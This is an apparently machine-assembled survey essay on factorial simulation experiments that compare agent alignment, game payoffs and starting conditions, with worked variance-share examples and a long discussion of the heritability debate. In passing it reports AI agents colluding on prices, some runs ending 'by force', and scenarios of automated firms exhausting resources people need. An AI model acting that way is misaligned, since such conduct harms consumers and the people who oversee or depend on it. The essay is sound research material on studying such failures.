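# Testing whether alignment or game structure matters more: factorial experiments in agent simulations

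## What is being compared: alignment, game and starting point

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. More and more of them now work alongside other agents in shared codebases, in markets and on online platforms. The outcome of these encounters depends on at least three things: each agent's alignment (how closely the objective it acts on matches the one its developers intended), the game (the payoffs and rules the agents face), and the state from which they start. Researchers can vary all three in a simulation and measure how much each contributes to the outcome. A study that varies them in combination, instead of one at a time, is a factorial experiment. No published study yet appears to combine different degrees of alignment with changes to both payoffs and starting conditions, so the evidence comes from experiments that cover only part of this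 design.

### The dispute

Some researchers see agents' objectives as the main source of risk. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises this view. In its model, a designer has a true reward function over outcomes but can give the agent only an approximation of it, and the agent picks the policy that scores highest on the approximation. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces outcomes that score well on the approximation and terribly on the true function. To make the objective safe, the designer would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behaviour is harmless in this model, and the harm comes from the agent's competence. But the model has a single agent and no strategic opponents, so it gives a reason to fear errors in objectives without showing how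 they compare with bad incentives among many agents.

Experiments with groups support the same conclusion, with qualifications. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) used Werewolf, a party game in which a village team of six tries to identify two hidden werewolves, and changed the objective of one of the eight language-model players. When a member of the village team pursued only its own survival, the village's win rate fell by an average of 13.75 percentage points from a baseline of about 71%. The largest drop for any combination of model and role was 37 points, though with 30 games per setting, few of the individual drops were statistically significant. The paper concludes that "even subtle" misalignment matters. That seems overstated, since replacing a team goal with a selfish one is a fairly large change. *Human Values Matter* (2026) comes closer to testing small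 errors. It shifts the values of agents in a simulated community of 25 residents by a measured amount and finds that many modest shifts can add up to systemic failure.

The other camp emphasizes the structure of the interaction. Andrew Critch made this case in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Robust agent-agnostic processes tend to continue to the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. His worrying example is a "production web" of companies that automate to keep up with one another until they run without people and use up resources that humans need to live. He tells this story twice, with software replacing managers first in one version and engineers first in the other, and competitive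 pressure produces the same ending in both.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that once other agents adapt, "getting the objective right" no longer separates success from failure. In their hypothetical example, rival reservation systems make phantom bookings, restaurants overbook in response, and diners find empty tables in fully booked restaurants, even though every reservation system does what its objective requires.

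There is experimental support for this too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each maximising its own profit. With a private channel, the agents had agreed on price floors by the third round, and even without any direct channel they matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. But the same study also has evidence that the agents' objectives matter, or at least that the choice of agent does. When three agents received incompatible instructions for one piece of software, 98% of runs with the Mythos 5 model ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Only the model changed, but these models differ in capability as well as alignment, so capability could also explain the result. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026)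 compares the effects of capability and institutional structure.

A population's starting point can also affect where it ends up. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 50 copies of one language model, Gemma 3 27B. At each step they showed one copy the opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between two positions. On one pair of positions, populations that began evenly split always settled on the same side, but when 45 of the 50 copies began on the opposite side, almost every run ended there. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, however, Gemma populations settled on renewables from every starting split. The starting split also made no difference on the original pair when the populations were copies of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

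Critch and his critics disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Critics of his stories replied that a company that ends up harming its own shareholders is misaligned in the ordinary sense, so making each system faithful to its owner would prevent most of the trouble. Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. Owners under competitive pressure would each accept a slightly less faithful system, and these small shortfalls multiply: 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is practically zero. On this account, the game structure causes harm partly by reducing alignment. A simulation can vary alignment and game structure independently, which is not possible in a real market.

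The answer affects where safety effort should go. If faulty objectives cause most of the harm, the priority is training and testing individual models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* applies this approach to multi-agent settings, proposing to identify which properties of agents cause bad collective outcomes and then test agents for them. Mechanism design becomes the priority if most of the harm comes from payoffs and rules. It involves writing rules that lead to acceptable results even when agents act in their own interest. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls for institutions that reshape the payoffs agents face, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even aligned systems can cause harm once they interact with other agents and institutions. Critch thought both kinds of intervention were valuable and "arguably necessary".

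Partial fixes are hard to interpret, though. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents competed for a limited pool of computing power. Prompts that ranked the system's rules above each agent's own task raised efficiency, but not to the optimum. A structuralist will cite the remaining gap as evidence that the game's structure matters, but the prompts may never have fully changed what the agents were trying to do.

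### What an agent simulation is

An agent simulation is a program in which several decision-makers act on a shared state, step by step, while the program records what happens. The simplest decision-makers are scripted, which means they follow a fixed rule such as "copy your partner's last move". The experimenter therefore knows exactly what they will do and can run millions of rounds with little computing power.

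Reinforcement learners have no such rule and instead adjust their behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward. The experimenter chooses the reward but not the resulting behaviour, which can be quite different between training runs with identical settings.

Language-model agents read a description of the situation in ordinary text and reply with a move. Their main attraction is that they resemble the agents companies deploy. However, they also bring habits from training that are not part of the game's design, and experimenters can alter their objectives only through instructions, further training or changes to the model's internals, none of which is guaranteed to work as intended. Some studies mix agent types to keep part of the setting under control. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) places one language model with five scripted partners in a game where the group must reach a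 joint contribution target or face a set risk of loss.

### Payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

A payoff matrix lists what a player receives for every combination of moves. The best-known one is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) gave language models this version:

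| Your payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 6 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| You defect | T = 10 (temptation) | P = 2 (punishment) |

The dilemma needs only the ordering T > R > P > S. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns you 10 instead of 6. If the other player defects, defecting earns you 2 instead of 0. So a player that cares only about its own points defects either way, and two such players earn 4 points in total instead of the 12 they would earn by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

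An experimenter can make the game harsher or milder while keeping the order of payoffs that makes it a dilemma. Cutting T from 10 to 7 reduces the gain from betraying a cooperator from 4 points to 1. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, as that study did, changes the stakes but not their order.

The payoffs are the points agents receive in the game. An agent's objective is what it tries to achieve with those points, which may not be to maximise its own. Suppose the developers intended each agent to maximise the pair's combined score. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields a total of 12 and defecting 10; against a defector, the totals are 10 and 4. A faithful agent therefore always cooperates, while a selfish agent in the same game always defects. If the developers instead intended each agent to serve a selfish owner, perfectly faithful agents defect, and making them more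 faithful helps nobody. Anyone claiming that alignment matters more or less than the game therefore has to state whose objective the agents were supposed to serve.

With that settled, the three things under comparison have fairly exact meanings:

- **Alignment fidelity** is how closely the objective an agent acts on matches the intended one. It is a quantity that an experimenter can raise or lower.
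- **Game parameters** are the features of the interaction that the experimenter sets: payoffs, number of players, length, information and rules. Even the headcount can matter. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds that coordination can amplify, create or overturn the biases of individual models, depending on the size of the group.
- **Starting conditions** are the state from which a run begins, such as the initial mix of behaviours, resources or messages.

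### Factors, levels and cells

In a factorial experiment, a factor is something the experimenter deliberately varies, a level is one of its settings, and a cell is one combination of levels. Replicates are repeated runs of the same cell, which show how much the outcome varies by chance.

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) crosses four factors in a public goods game, a many-player relative of the prisoner's dilemma. Ten players decide how much of their wealth to put into a pool, which the game triples and divides equally, so each token contributed returns only 0.3 to the contributor. The factors are the language model (three levels), the share of "anchor" agents in the group (0%, 10% or 20%), whether players act anonymously or in public, and whether they know when the game will end. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 cells, each run three times, for a total of 108 sessions.

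### A two-by-two example

The smallest design that can compare alignment with the game has two factors with two levels each. The cooperation rates here are made up, and the agents' intended objective is the good of the group.

| | Mild game | Harsh game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High fidelity | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Lower fidelity | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Average | 85% | 45% | 65% |

The main effect of a factor is how much the outcome changes when that factor changes, averaged over the settings of the other factors. It is 80 − 50 = 30 points for alignment and 85 − 45 = 40 points for the game, so the game matters somewhat more on this measure.

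Neither average describes the lower-fidelity agents well. Faithful agents lose 20 points when they move to the harsh game, while lower-fidelity agents lose 60. The effect of one factor depends on the setting of the other, which is called an interaction. The effect of fidelity also depends on the game, with lower-fidelity agents 10 points below faithful ones in the mild game and 50 points below in the harsh one.

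Variance shares put main effects and interactions on one scale. The share of a factor X in an outcome Y is

Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y),

that is, the variance of the average outcomes at each level of X, divided by the variance of all the outcomes. Here the four cells lie 25, 5, 15 and 45 points from the overall mean of 65. Squaring those distances and averaging them gives a total variance of 725. The two fidelity averages each lie 15 points from the mean, for a variance of 225, or 31% of the total. The two game averages lie 20 points away, which gives 400, or 55%. The remaining 100, about 14%, belongs to the interaction. Because the calculation squares distances, a lead of 40 points to 30 turns into one of 55% to 31%.

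These shares hold only for the levels chosen, and making the harsh game harsher would change them. The example also treats the cell averages as exact, but real runs are noisy, so estimating the shares from them takes more care.

In practice interactions can be larger than this. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) crossed six models with ten payoff scales and five languages, 300 cells in all. The choice of model explained 44.8% of the variance in the cell averages and the payoff scale only 4.3%, but the interaction between the two explained 19.1%. Anyone who looked only at main effects would have concluded that the size of the payoffs hardly matters, when it matters a good deal and does so differently for different models. (Swapping one model for another changes much besides alignment, so the 44.8% is not a measure of alignment's share.)

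Researchers should also run every cell because the factors can interact. Suppose a researcher starts from the best cell of the two-by-two table, where cooperation is 90%, and changes one factor at a time. Lower fidelity reduces cooperation by 10 percentage points, and the harsh game reduces it by 20. Adding these losses predicts 60% cooperation when lower fidelity and the harsh game are combined. Cooperation in that cell is actually 20%, and extra replicates in the other three cells would not reveal this.

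## Why the answer depends on the ranges sampled

Running every cell reveals the interactions, but the variance shares still describe only the levels in the design. Even a model with no interaction shows how far they can move. Suppose the outcome is

Y = aX + bZ,

where X is alignment fidelity, Z is a game parameter, and the slopes a and b are the changes in the outcome for each unit of X and Z. The experimenter draws X and Z independently and uniformly, so every value within a range is equally likely. A uniform variable whose range has width w has a variance of w²/12, and multiplying a variable by a multiplies its variance by a². Alignment therefore contributes a²w²/12 to the variance of Y, where w is the width of its range. The game contributes the same expression with its own slope and width.

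With equal slopes and equal ranges, alignment (X) and the game's payoffs (Z) each explain half the variance. If the experimenter doubles the range of X, its contribution quadruples, so alignment explains 80% of the variance and the game 20%. Doubling the range of Z instead reverses those shares. In both cases, the agents respond to alignment and payoffs exactly as before. A researcher can therefore correctly calculate that alignment explains most of the variance by testing agents from highly altruistic to spiteful on payoffs that barely differ, or that the game does by testing near-identical agents on very different payoffs.

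### A donation game worked by hand

Interactions make the shares even more sensitive to the ranges sampled. In the donation game, a player can give up an amount c to provide the other player with a benefit b (b no longer denotes a slope). *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) treats this game as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, with b greater than c.

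An altruism weight α sets how much the player values a point for the other player relative to a point for itself. A player with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 1 counts both players equally. If the developers intended their agents to maximise the pair's combined score, α is a simple measure of alignment, with α = 1 being perfect fidelity to that intention.

When the player helps, it gains αb and loses c, as it values the outcome, so it helps when α exceeds c/b. This cost-benefit ratio, r, is the game parameter. When r is close to 1, the helper loses almost as much as the other player receives.

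Let Y be 1 if the agent helps and 0 if it refuses. If a fraction p of agents help, the variance of Y is p(1 − p). We can then calculate each factor's share of this variance for any choice of ranges.

When α and r both range from 0 to 1, half of all combinations have α above r, so p = 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. An agent with a given α helps in a fraction α of the games, so E[Y|α] = α, which has a variance of 1/12. Dividing by 0.25 gives alignment a share of 1/3. In a game with a given r, a fraction 1 − r of the agents help. This fraction also has a variance of 1/12, so the game's share is also 1/3. The interaction accounts for the remaining third.

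When nearly faithful agents, with α from 0.9 to 1, play the same games, p is 0.95 and the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. E[Y|α] is still α, but over a range of 0.1 its variance is only 0.1²/12 = 0.00083, or about 2% of the total. Everyone helps when r is below 0.9, and above that the fraction helping falls linearly from 1 to 0. The mean square of that fraction is 0.9 + 0.1/3 = 0.9333. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.9025, leaves 0.0308 for the game, or 65% of the total. The interaction accounts for the other 33%.

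When the sample includes all kinds of agents but only similar games, with r from 0.4 to 0.5, p is 0.55 and the variance is 0.2475. The game contributes 0.00083, or 0.3% of the variance. Agents with α below 0.4 never help, those above 0.5 always do, and the probability of helping rises linearly in between, so the mean square of E[Y|α] is 0.5 + 0.1/3 = 0.5333. Subtracting 0.55² leaves 0.2308, so alignment accounts for 93% of the variance and interaction for about 6%.

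When nearly faithful agents play a single hard game with r = 0.95, those with α above 0.95 help and the rest refuse. The variance in helping is 0.25, and alignment explains all of it.

| α | r | Agents that help | Alignment | Game | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 95% | 2% | 65% | 33% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 55% | 93% | 0.3% | 6% |
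| 0.9 to 1 | 0.95 only | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Every row uses the same decision rule. The second and fourth rows also use the same agents, yet alignment explains almost none of the variance in the second and all of it in the fourth. The last row repeats the first on a smaller scale. If r stayed below 0.9, those nearly faithful agents would always help, leaving no variance to divide between alignment and game structure.

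*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) also uses a ratio of 0.95 in its simulations. It notes that the game approaches a pure transfer from one player to the other as the cost nears the benefit. Half the agents fail in the fourth row, but at r = 0.95 each refusal reduces the pair's net gain by only 5% of b. Measuring the pair's net gain instead of the rate of helping takes this into account. With b held constant and both ranges from 0 to 1, the shares then change from a third each to 16% for alignment, 64% for the game and 20% for the interaction, because r now affects how much each act of help is worth as well as whether it happens.

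The result also depends on the scale on which settings are evenly spaced. Suppose an experimenter has an alignment dial f, spreads its settings evenly from 0 to 1, and does not know that α = f². The shares of the helping rate become 40%, 25% and 35%, because settings spaced evenly in f are not spaced evenly in α.

Real experiments cover only part of these scales. *Coopshift* (2026) gave language models a three-player donation game in which the total benefit to the other two players was 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 or 2.4 times the cost. The cost was therefore 0.91, 0.71, 0.50 or 0.42 of the total benefit, so the design included no games where helping cost only a small fraction of the benefit. If agents followed the altruism rule in those four games, with α spread evenly from 0 to 1, alignment would explain 54% of the variance in helping, the game 16% and the interaction 30%. With α between 0.9 and 1, the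 interaction's share would rise to 70%, but 98% of agents would help, leaving little variance to explain.

In other dilemmas the threshold can also depend on what the agent expects the other player to do. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) uses the threshold (T − R + P − S)/(T + R − P − S), which reduces to c/b in the donation game. For the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, it is 6/14, or about 0.43. This threshold is right for an agent that thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. It rises to 0.67 if the agent is sure the other player will cooperate and falls to 0.25 if it is sure the other player will defect. An agent with α = 0.5 would therefore defect against a player it was sure would cooperate, and cooperate with one it was sure would defect. An experimenter who varies α in such a game needs to know what the agents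 believe about each other.

### The heritability debate

Geneticists and philosophers have argued about the same problem for half a century. The broad-sense heritability of a trait is the share of its variance in a population that is due to genetic differences, V_G/V_P (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Heritability*). It is a variance share with genotype as the factor, and researchers usually calculate it by analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variation in an outcome among its sources. The statistician Ronald Fisher was already warning in 1918 against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'" (Bourrat 2022).

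In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued from the high heritability of IQ among white Americans that the gap in average scores between black and white Americans was largely genetic. Shen and Feldman (2022) explain in *Diversity and its causes* that this inference fails because heritability within each of two groups does not show what causes a difference between them. The evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this with seeds from one mixed variety planted in two pots, one of which lacks nitrogen. Plants in the same pot differ because of their genes, but the difference between the pots is due entirely to the soil. Similarly, alignment could explain all the differences among agents within each of two markets and none of the difference between the markets.

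Lewontin made the general argument in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men lay bricks, you can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But suppose a second pair divides the work, so that one man prepares mortar and his partner builds with it. Measuring the amounts of mortar and brick then says nothing about who contributed more to the wall. Genes and environment work together like the second pair, so nobody can say how many inches of a person's height come from genes. Researchers therefore asked instead how much of the variation around the average goes with variation in each factor. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which genotypes and environments the population happens to contain. Genetic variance can be small because genes hardly affect the trait, or because everyone in the population has the same relevant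 genes, and the analysis cannot distinguish the two. Alignment's share of the variance in the donation game is 2% for the second reason. Alignment decides whether an agent helps, but the agents are nearly identical in alignment.

Lewontin wanted researchers to study norms of reaction instead, which are curves showing how one genotype's trait changes across environments. In one of his diagrams, two genotypes both do better as the temperature rises, but their curves cross. Averaged over the whole temperature range, they do equally well, so genotype has no main effect, but the interaction is strong. If most of the population lives at the cold end, one genotype is consistently better, and the analysis shows a strong genetic effect with hardly any interaction. Lewontin also plotted real data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures for many versions of one chromosome, and those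 curves crossed repeatedly.

In the donation game, an agent's norm of reaction is a step function, because the agent helps at every r below its α and at none above it. Different agents' steps never cross, since a more altruistic agent helps at least as often at every r, but the shares still vary between 2% and 100%.

Lewontin also attacked the idea that a factor's share is the amount of variance that would disappear if the factor stopped varying. Fixing a factor can increase the total variance. In the donation game, nearly faithful agents facing the full range of r have a variance of 0.0475, and the game's share is 65%. Fixing r at 0.95 raises the variance to 0.25, more than five times as much, while fixing it anywhere below 0.9 reduces the variance to zero. The 65% is the average reduction across all the values at which r could be fixed, and the effect of fixing r at any one value may be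 far from that average.

He allowed an exception for effects that simply add, as in Y = aX + bZ. Differences between genotypes are then the same in every environment, so the analysis can recover them. But it recovers only the slopes, and the shares of variance still depend on the squared ranges. A small measured interaction also doesn't prove that effects add, because a narrow range tends to make interactions look small. The interaction's share is 6% in the third row of the table and a third over the full ranges.

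### Replies to Lewontin

The philosopher Robert Northcott accepts the criticism and proposes a replacement. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008), he defines the strength of a cause as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W),

which is the outcome with the cause at its actual level C₁, minus the outcome at a chosen baseline C₀, with the background conditions W the same in both. His invented example has three fertilisers and three plant breeds. Average height ranges from 20 to 80 across fertilisers and only from 45 to 55 across breeds, so analysis of variance puts fertiliser far ahead, with a sum of squares of 5,400 against 150. But a farmer needs to know what the available changes would achieve. Starting from equal mixtures, using the best fertiliser on half the plants adds 7.5 units, while using the best breed for two-thirds of them adds 2.5. If the farmer can only extend the best fertiliser to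 40% of the plants but can switch entirely to the best breed, the gains are 3 and 5, and the ranking reverses.

The same happens with agents. Suppose agents with α = 0.6 face a game with r = 0.7, so nobody helps. Raising α to 0.8 gets them to help, but lowering r to 0.65 doesn't. If the developers can only raise α to 0.65 but the platform can lower r to 0.5, only changing the game works.

This approach gives up on a general ranking. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, considers pooling many possible populations into one large analysis of variance, but objects that this still gives a single answer when the right answer varies with circumstances. The choice of baseline alone can determine the answer. If Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty, his shot has its full effect compared with nobody shooting, but no effect compared with Watson shooting instead. The comparison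 with Watson is the relevant one when another agent would do what a faithful agent refuses to do, as in Critch's agent-agnostic processes.

Pierrick Bourrat, also a philosopher, thinks heritability can have a causal meaning if one states the population. In *Heritability, causal influence and locality* (2019), he treats something as a cause if changing its value would change the effect. In his example, one genotype out of four affects the risk of skin cancer. Heritability is zero in a population without that genotype and positive in a population with it, though the biology is the same. Bourrat traces this locality to three features: populations differ in how the cause is distributed, the cause may act differently at different values of its own, and its effect may change with the background. The donation game has all three. Raising α has no effect until α passes r, so its effect depends on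 both its own value and r. Bourrat also notes that a variance share combines how widely a cause varies with how strongly it acts, which correspond to w and a in a²w²/12.

Bourrat doesn't think this makes heritability worthless. He argues that many causal findings in medicine and psychology also stop holding when conditions change, so rejecting heritability for that reason would mean rejecting them too. His paper *When local causes are more explanatorily useful* extends the argument to average effects in randomised trials. If a genotype increases anxiety in one environment and reduces it in another, its average effect can be zero, so the useful results are those for each environment. Averaging Northcott's measure over very different backgrounds creates the same problem.

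The strongest defence of a causal reading comes from Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*. He argues that heritability above zero is evidence of causation because it shows an association, and because changing the genetic variance alone should change the variance of the trait. He has five answers to the charge of locality:

- Whether an estimate carries over to other populations is an empirical matter, and reflection alone cannot settle it.
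- Some estimates do carry over. Studies in several countries have found high heritability for general intelligence.
- An estimate that fails to carry over may still describe a real cause in the population it came from.
- Demanding knowledge of every possible environment would rule out ordinary findings, such as that eating sugar causes diabetes.
- People can know that something is a cause without knowing the mechanism. An extra chromosome 21 lowers IQ, though much about how it does so is unknown.

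Egeland concedes that heritability does not always justify a causal inference, and that large gene-environment interactions or correlations can prevent one. He holds a minority view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus among philosophers of biology that broad heritability is uninformative, with Neven Sesardic, Christopher Pearson and Omri Tal among the dissenters.

His replies succeed against the claim that a local result cannot be causal. They help less with comparing alignment and game structure. Nobody doubts that both can affect outcomes, and in a simulation the experimenter sets both directly, so causation is easy to establish. The two camps disagree about which matters more in systems outside the simulation, and for that question Lewontin's objection keeps its force. (He went further and called simple analysis of variance of human traits useless, which doesn't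 follow. A share is a perfectly good description of a population one actually cares about.)

### Where the analogy fails

Human geneticists can't clone people and raise the copies in chosen environments, so they can hardly ever draw norms of reaction for complex human traits. Experimenters with simulated agents can run the same agent in as many games as they like and map the whole response surface, which is the outcome at every combination of α and r. They can then calculate the shares for any population within the mapped range.

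Experimenters can also assign agents to games at random. Egeland retells a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks in which a society denies schooling to red-haired children. Genes for red hair then predict low test scores, but discrimination causes the low scores. Random assignment prevents this confusion in a simulation, but it may also create a population unlike any real one. If Critch is right that competitive pressure makes owners accept less faithful systems, harsh games and low fidelity go together in practice. When the factors are correlated, they share part of the variance, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

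Researchers lose the advantage of control when they swap one model for another instead of setting α. In *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, Taylor (2006) points out that a difference between two crop varieties does not identify which measurable genetic factors produced it. Similarly, a difference between language models, such as the six in the payoff-scaling experiment, does not identify which of their properties produced it.

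A heritability estimate at least describes a population that exists, but shares of variance from a simulation grid running from 0 to 1 describe only the grid, unless the experimenter has some reason to think real systems are distributed the same way.

Experimenters also can't test every combination of settings for realistic agents. Ten settings with five levels each make almost ten million combinations, so most things are held constant, including the wording of the prompt. The choice of constants can determine which factor ranks as most important. Radišić, Lauvernet and Vidard found in *Impact of input forcings variability on the global sensitivity analysis* that the order of importance of soil parameters in a model of water flow changed with the rainfall input. They obtained a single ranking by aggregating over natural variation in rain, and experimenters could similarly aggregate over variation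 in prompts.

### Choosing and reporting ranges

The experimenter should first name the population of systems the shares are meant to describe. It might be the purchasing agents now trading on one marketplace, or the models a company expects to release next year. Shen and Feldman list the options for the distribution: uniform, chosen to suit the researcher's interests, or based on the actual population and its history. The experimenter should aim for the last. For the marketplace, the range of r should come from its real transactions and the range of α from tests of the agents that trade there. If nobody has measured a range, the experimenter should report it as a guess and give the reasons for it. The experimenter should also choose the outcome and the scale of each factor before seeing results, since changing either can change the shares.

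The runs should cover more than the named population, because a design that stops at r = 0.9 cannot show that nearly faithful agents fail at 0.95. Wide coverage also protects against a poor guess. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (a Sobol' index is a variance share), recommend wide intervals with more probability near the best estimate, which keeps extreme values in the data without letting them dominate the answer. Extra levels are most useful near a threshold, where behaviour changes fastest.

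The report should give slopes and thresholds beside the shares. For the donation game, "agents help when α exceeds r" is a complete description, and readers can use it to calculate the shares for their own population. Most agents will need a set of curves, such as the cooperation rate against r at several levels of α. The report should also give the total variance, because 100% of a tiny variance may not matter. It should include the effects of changes that somebody could make, in Northcott's form, such as developers raising α by the amount a known method achieves or the platform cutting the cost of helping by a fifth. It should also mention factors that do not vary. Pearce (2011), in *Epidemiology in a changing world*, applies Lewontin's distinction to risk factors that are present throughout a population. Similarly, a payoff rule common to every agent on a platform explains none of the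 differences between them but could still cause most of the harm.

Finally, experimenters can check their result by recomputing the shares under other plausible ranges. This often takes little computation, because they can reuse existing runs and give more weight to those that resemble the new population, as long as the new ranges lie inside the old ones. The method in *Robustness of the Sobol' Indices to Distributional Uncertainty*, also by Hart and Gremaud (2018), needs no further runs of the model. Such checks can overturn a conclusion. In ecological modelling, *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis* (Paleari and Confalonieri, 2016) drew alternative parameter distributions from published data and found that the rankings reversed.

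If the ranking reverses, the useful result is the point at which it does. In the linear model, alignment matters more than the game whenever its absolute slope times its range is larger than the same product for the game. In the donation game with r spread from 0 to 1, the two tie when α also runs from 0 to 1. If α is restricted to the top half of its scale, the game accounts for 56% of the variance and alignment for 11%.

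## Grading alignment through objectives, instructions and the share of misaligned agents

After choosing a range for alignment, an experimenter needs a way to produce the levels within it. The simplest methods are to edit the reward an agent learns from, rewrite a language model's instructions, or change how many agents in the group are misaligned. None of these requires changing the internals of a finished model.

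### Altruism weights

The altruism weight α from the donation game works in any game with numerical payoffs: the agent maximises its own payoff plus α times the other player's. Researchers write this weight in several ways. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use s, the proportion of its reward that an agent keeps, and divide the rest equally among the other n − 1 players. This gives

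α = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s),

so agents with s = 1/n count everyone equally.

The researchers trained groups of reinforcement learners. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties and never regrow once it is bare. The agents first learned to play selfishly, and the researchers then lowered s in steps. When s fell from 0.33 to 0.29 (α rose from 0.33 to 0.4), the group's average reward rose from 295 to 540, and further sharing did not improve it. In Clean Up, where someone has to leave the apples to clean a river, the agents needed an α of about 0.5. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards did not help because the cooperative strategy already benefited selfish agents.

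Each game has a largest s at which agents still cooperate fully, which Willis and colleagues call its self-interest level. In the two-player donation game, it is 1/(1 + r), where r is the cost-benefit ratio. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) shows that adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change this level.

Willis and colleagues started the agents at each level of s from the policies learned at the previous level, so agents with a lower s had also trained for longer. In a factorial experiment, this would make it hard to separate the effect of s from the effect of earlier training. When they checked their results with fresh runs at a few settings, agents that had never learned to be selfish in a group cooperated at an s slightly above the estimated limit. A factorial experiment should therefore train the agents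 in each cell separately, from the same starting point.

A single weight also cannot express every social preference. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, add a fairness setting ρ:

u = (a·own^ρ + (1 − a)·other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here a is the weight on the agent's own payoff. When ρ = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. In the limit as ρ goes to minus infinity, the agent's preferences depend only on the smaller payoff. With equal weights, an agent with ρ = 1 prefers payoffs of 10 and 0 to payoffs of 4 and 4, while an agent at the other limit prefers 4 and 4. If the developers wanted fair outcomes, an agent with the right altruism weight can still be misaligned.

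### Social value orientation

Psychologists describe the same trade-off as an angle, called social value orientation. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses it to make a car take account of a pedestrian's interests:

u = cos(θ)·own + sin(θ)·other.

An agent at 0° is selfish, one at 45° counts both payoffs equally, and one at 90° ignores its own payoff. An agent with a negative angle wants the other to do badly. For angles between −90° and 90°, α is tan θ. The standard categories are competitive (below −12.04°), individualistic (−12.04° to 22.45°), prosocial (22.45° to 57.15°) and altruistic (above 57.15°). An "individualist" can therefore have an α as high as 0.41, and at that value it helps in any donation game where the cost is below 41% of the benefit.

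With more than two players, "other" may mean each other player or the average of them all, and the choice can change how an agent is classified. In Commons Harvest, agents with α = 0.4 towards each of the six others have an angle of 22° on the first reading, which makes them individualists, and 67° on the second, which makes them altruists.

Some reinforcement-learning studies use the angle differently. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) treats it as a target for how rewards divide between an agent and its group, and reduces the agent's reward when it misses that target. At 45° the target is equal shares, which favors fairness more than a high total.

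If the developers want two agents to maximise their combined score, fidelity is highest at 45° and falls on both sides, so a larger angle does not always mean better alignment. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, found a similar pattern in groups of eight language-model agents sharing a renewable resource. They drew the leader's angle at random from within one of the four categories and described the resulting persona in the leader's prompt. With GPT-4o and instructions to be truthful, groups with a competitive leader harvested 101 units in total, those with an individualist 165, those with a prosocial leader 221 and those with an altruist 182. A straight line fitted through the angles would miss this peak. The altruistic leaders took about 3 units per cycle when roughly 6 would have been sustainable, so part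 of the resource went unused.

### Mixed and noisy rewards

Misalignment need not be selfishness. For any wrong objective, the experimenter can give the agent

(1 − λ)·true reward + λ·wrong reward,

and raise λ from 0 to 1. The altruism weight is a special case: if the true reward is the pair's total and the wrong one is the agent's own payoff, then α = 1 − λ.

Behaviour need not change smoothly with λ, the weight on the wrong reward. Suppose action A earns 10 in true reward and 0 in wrong reward, while action B earns 6 and 8. The agent chooses A until λ reaches 1/3 and B afterwards, so the true reward drops abruptly from 10 to 6. An experimenter who tested only λ = 0 and λ = 0.3 would conclude that the mixture was harmless.

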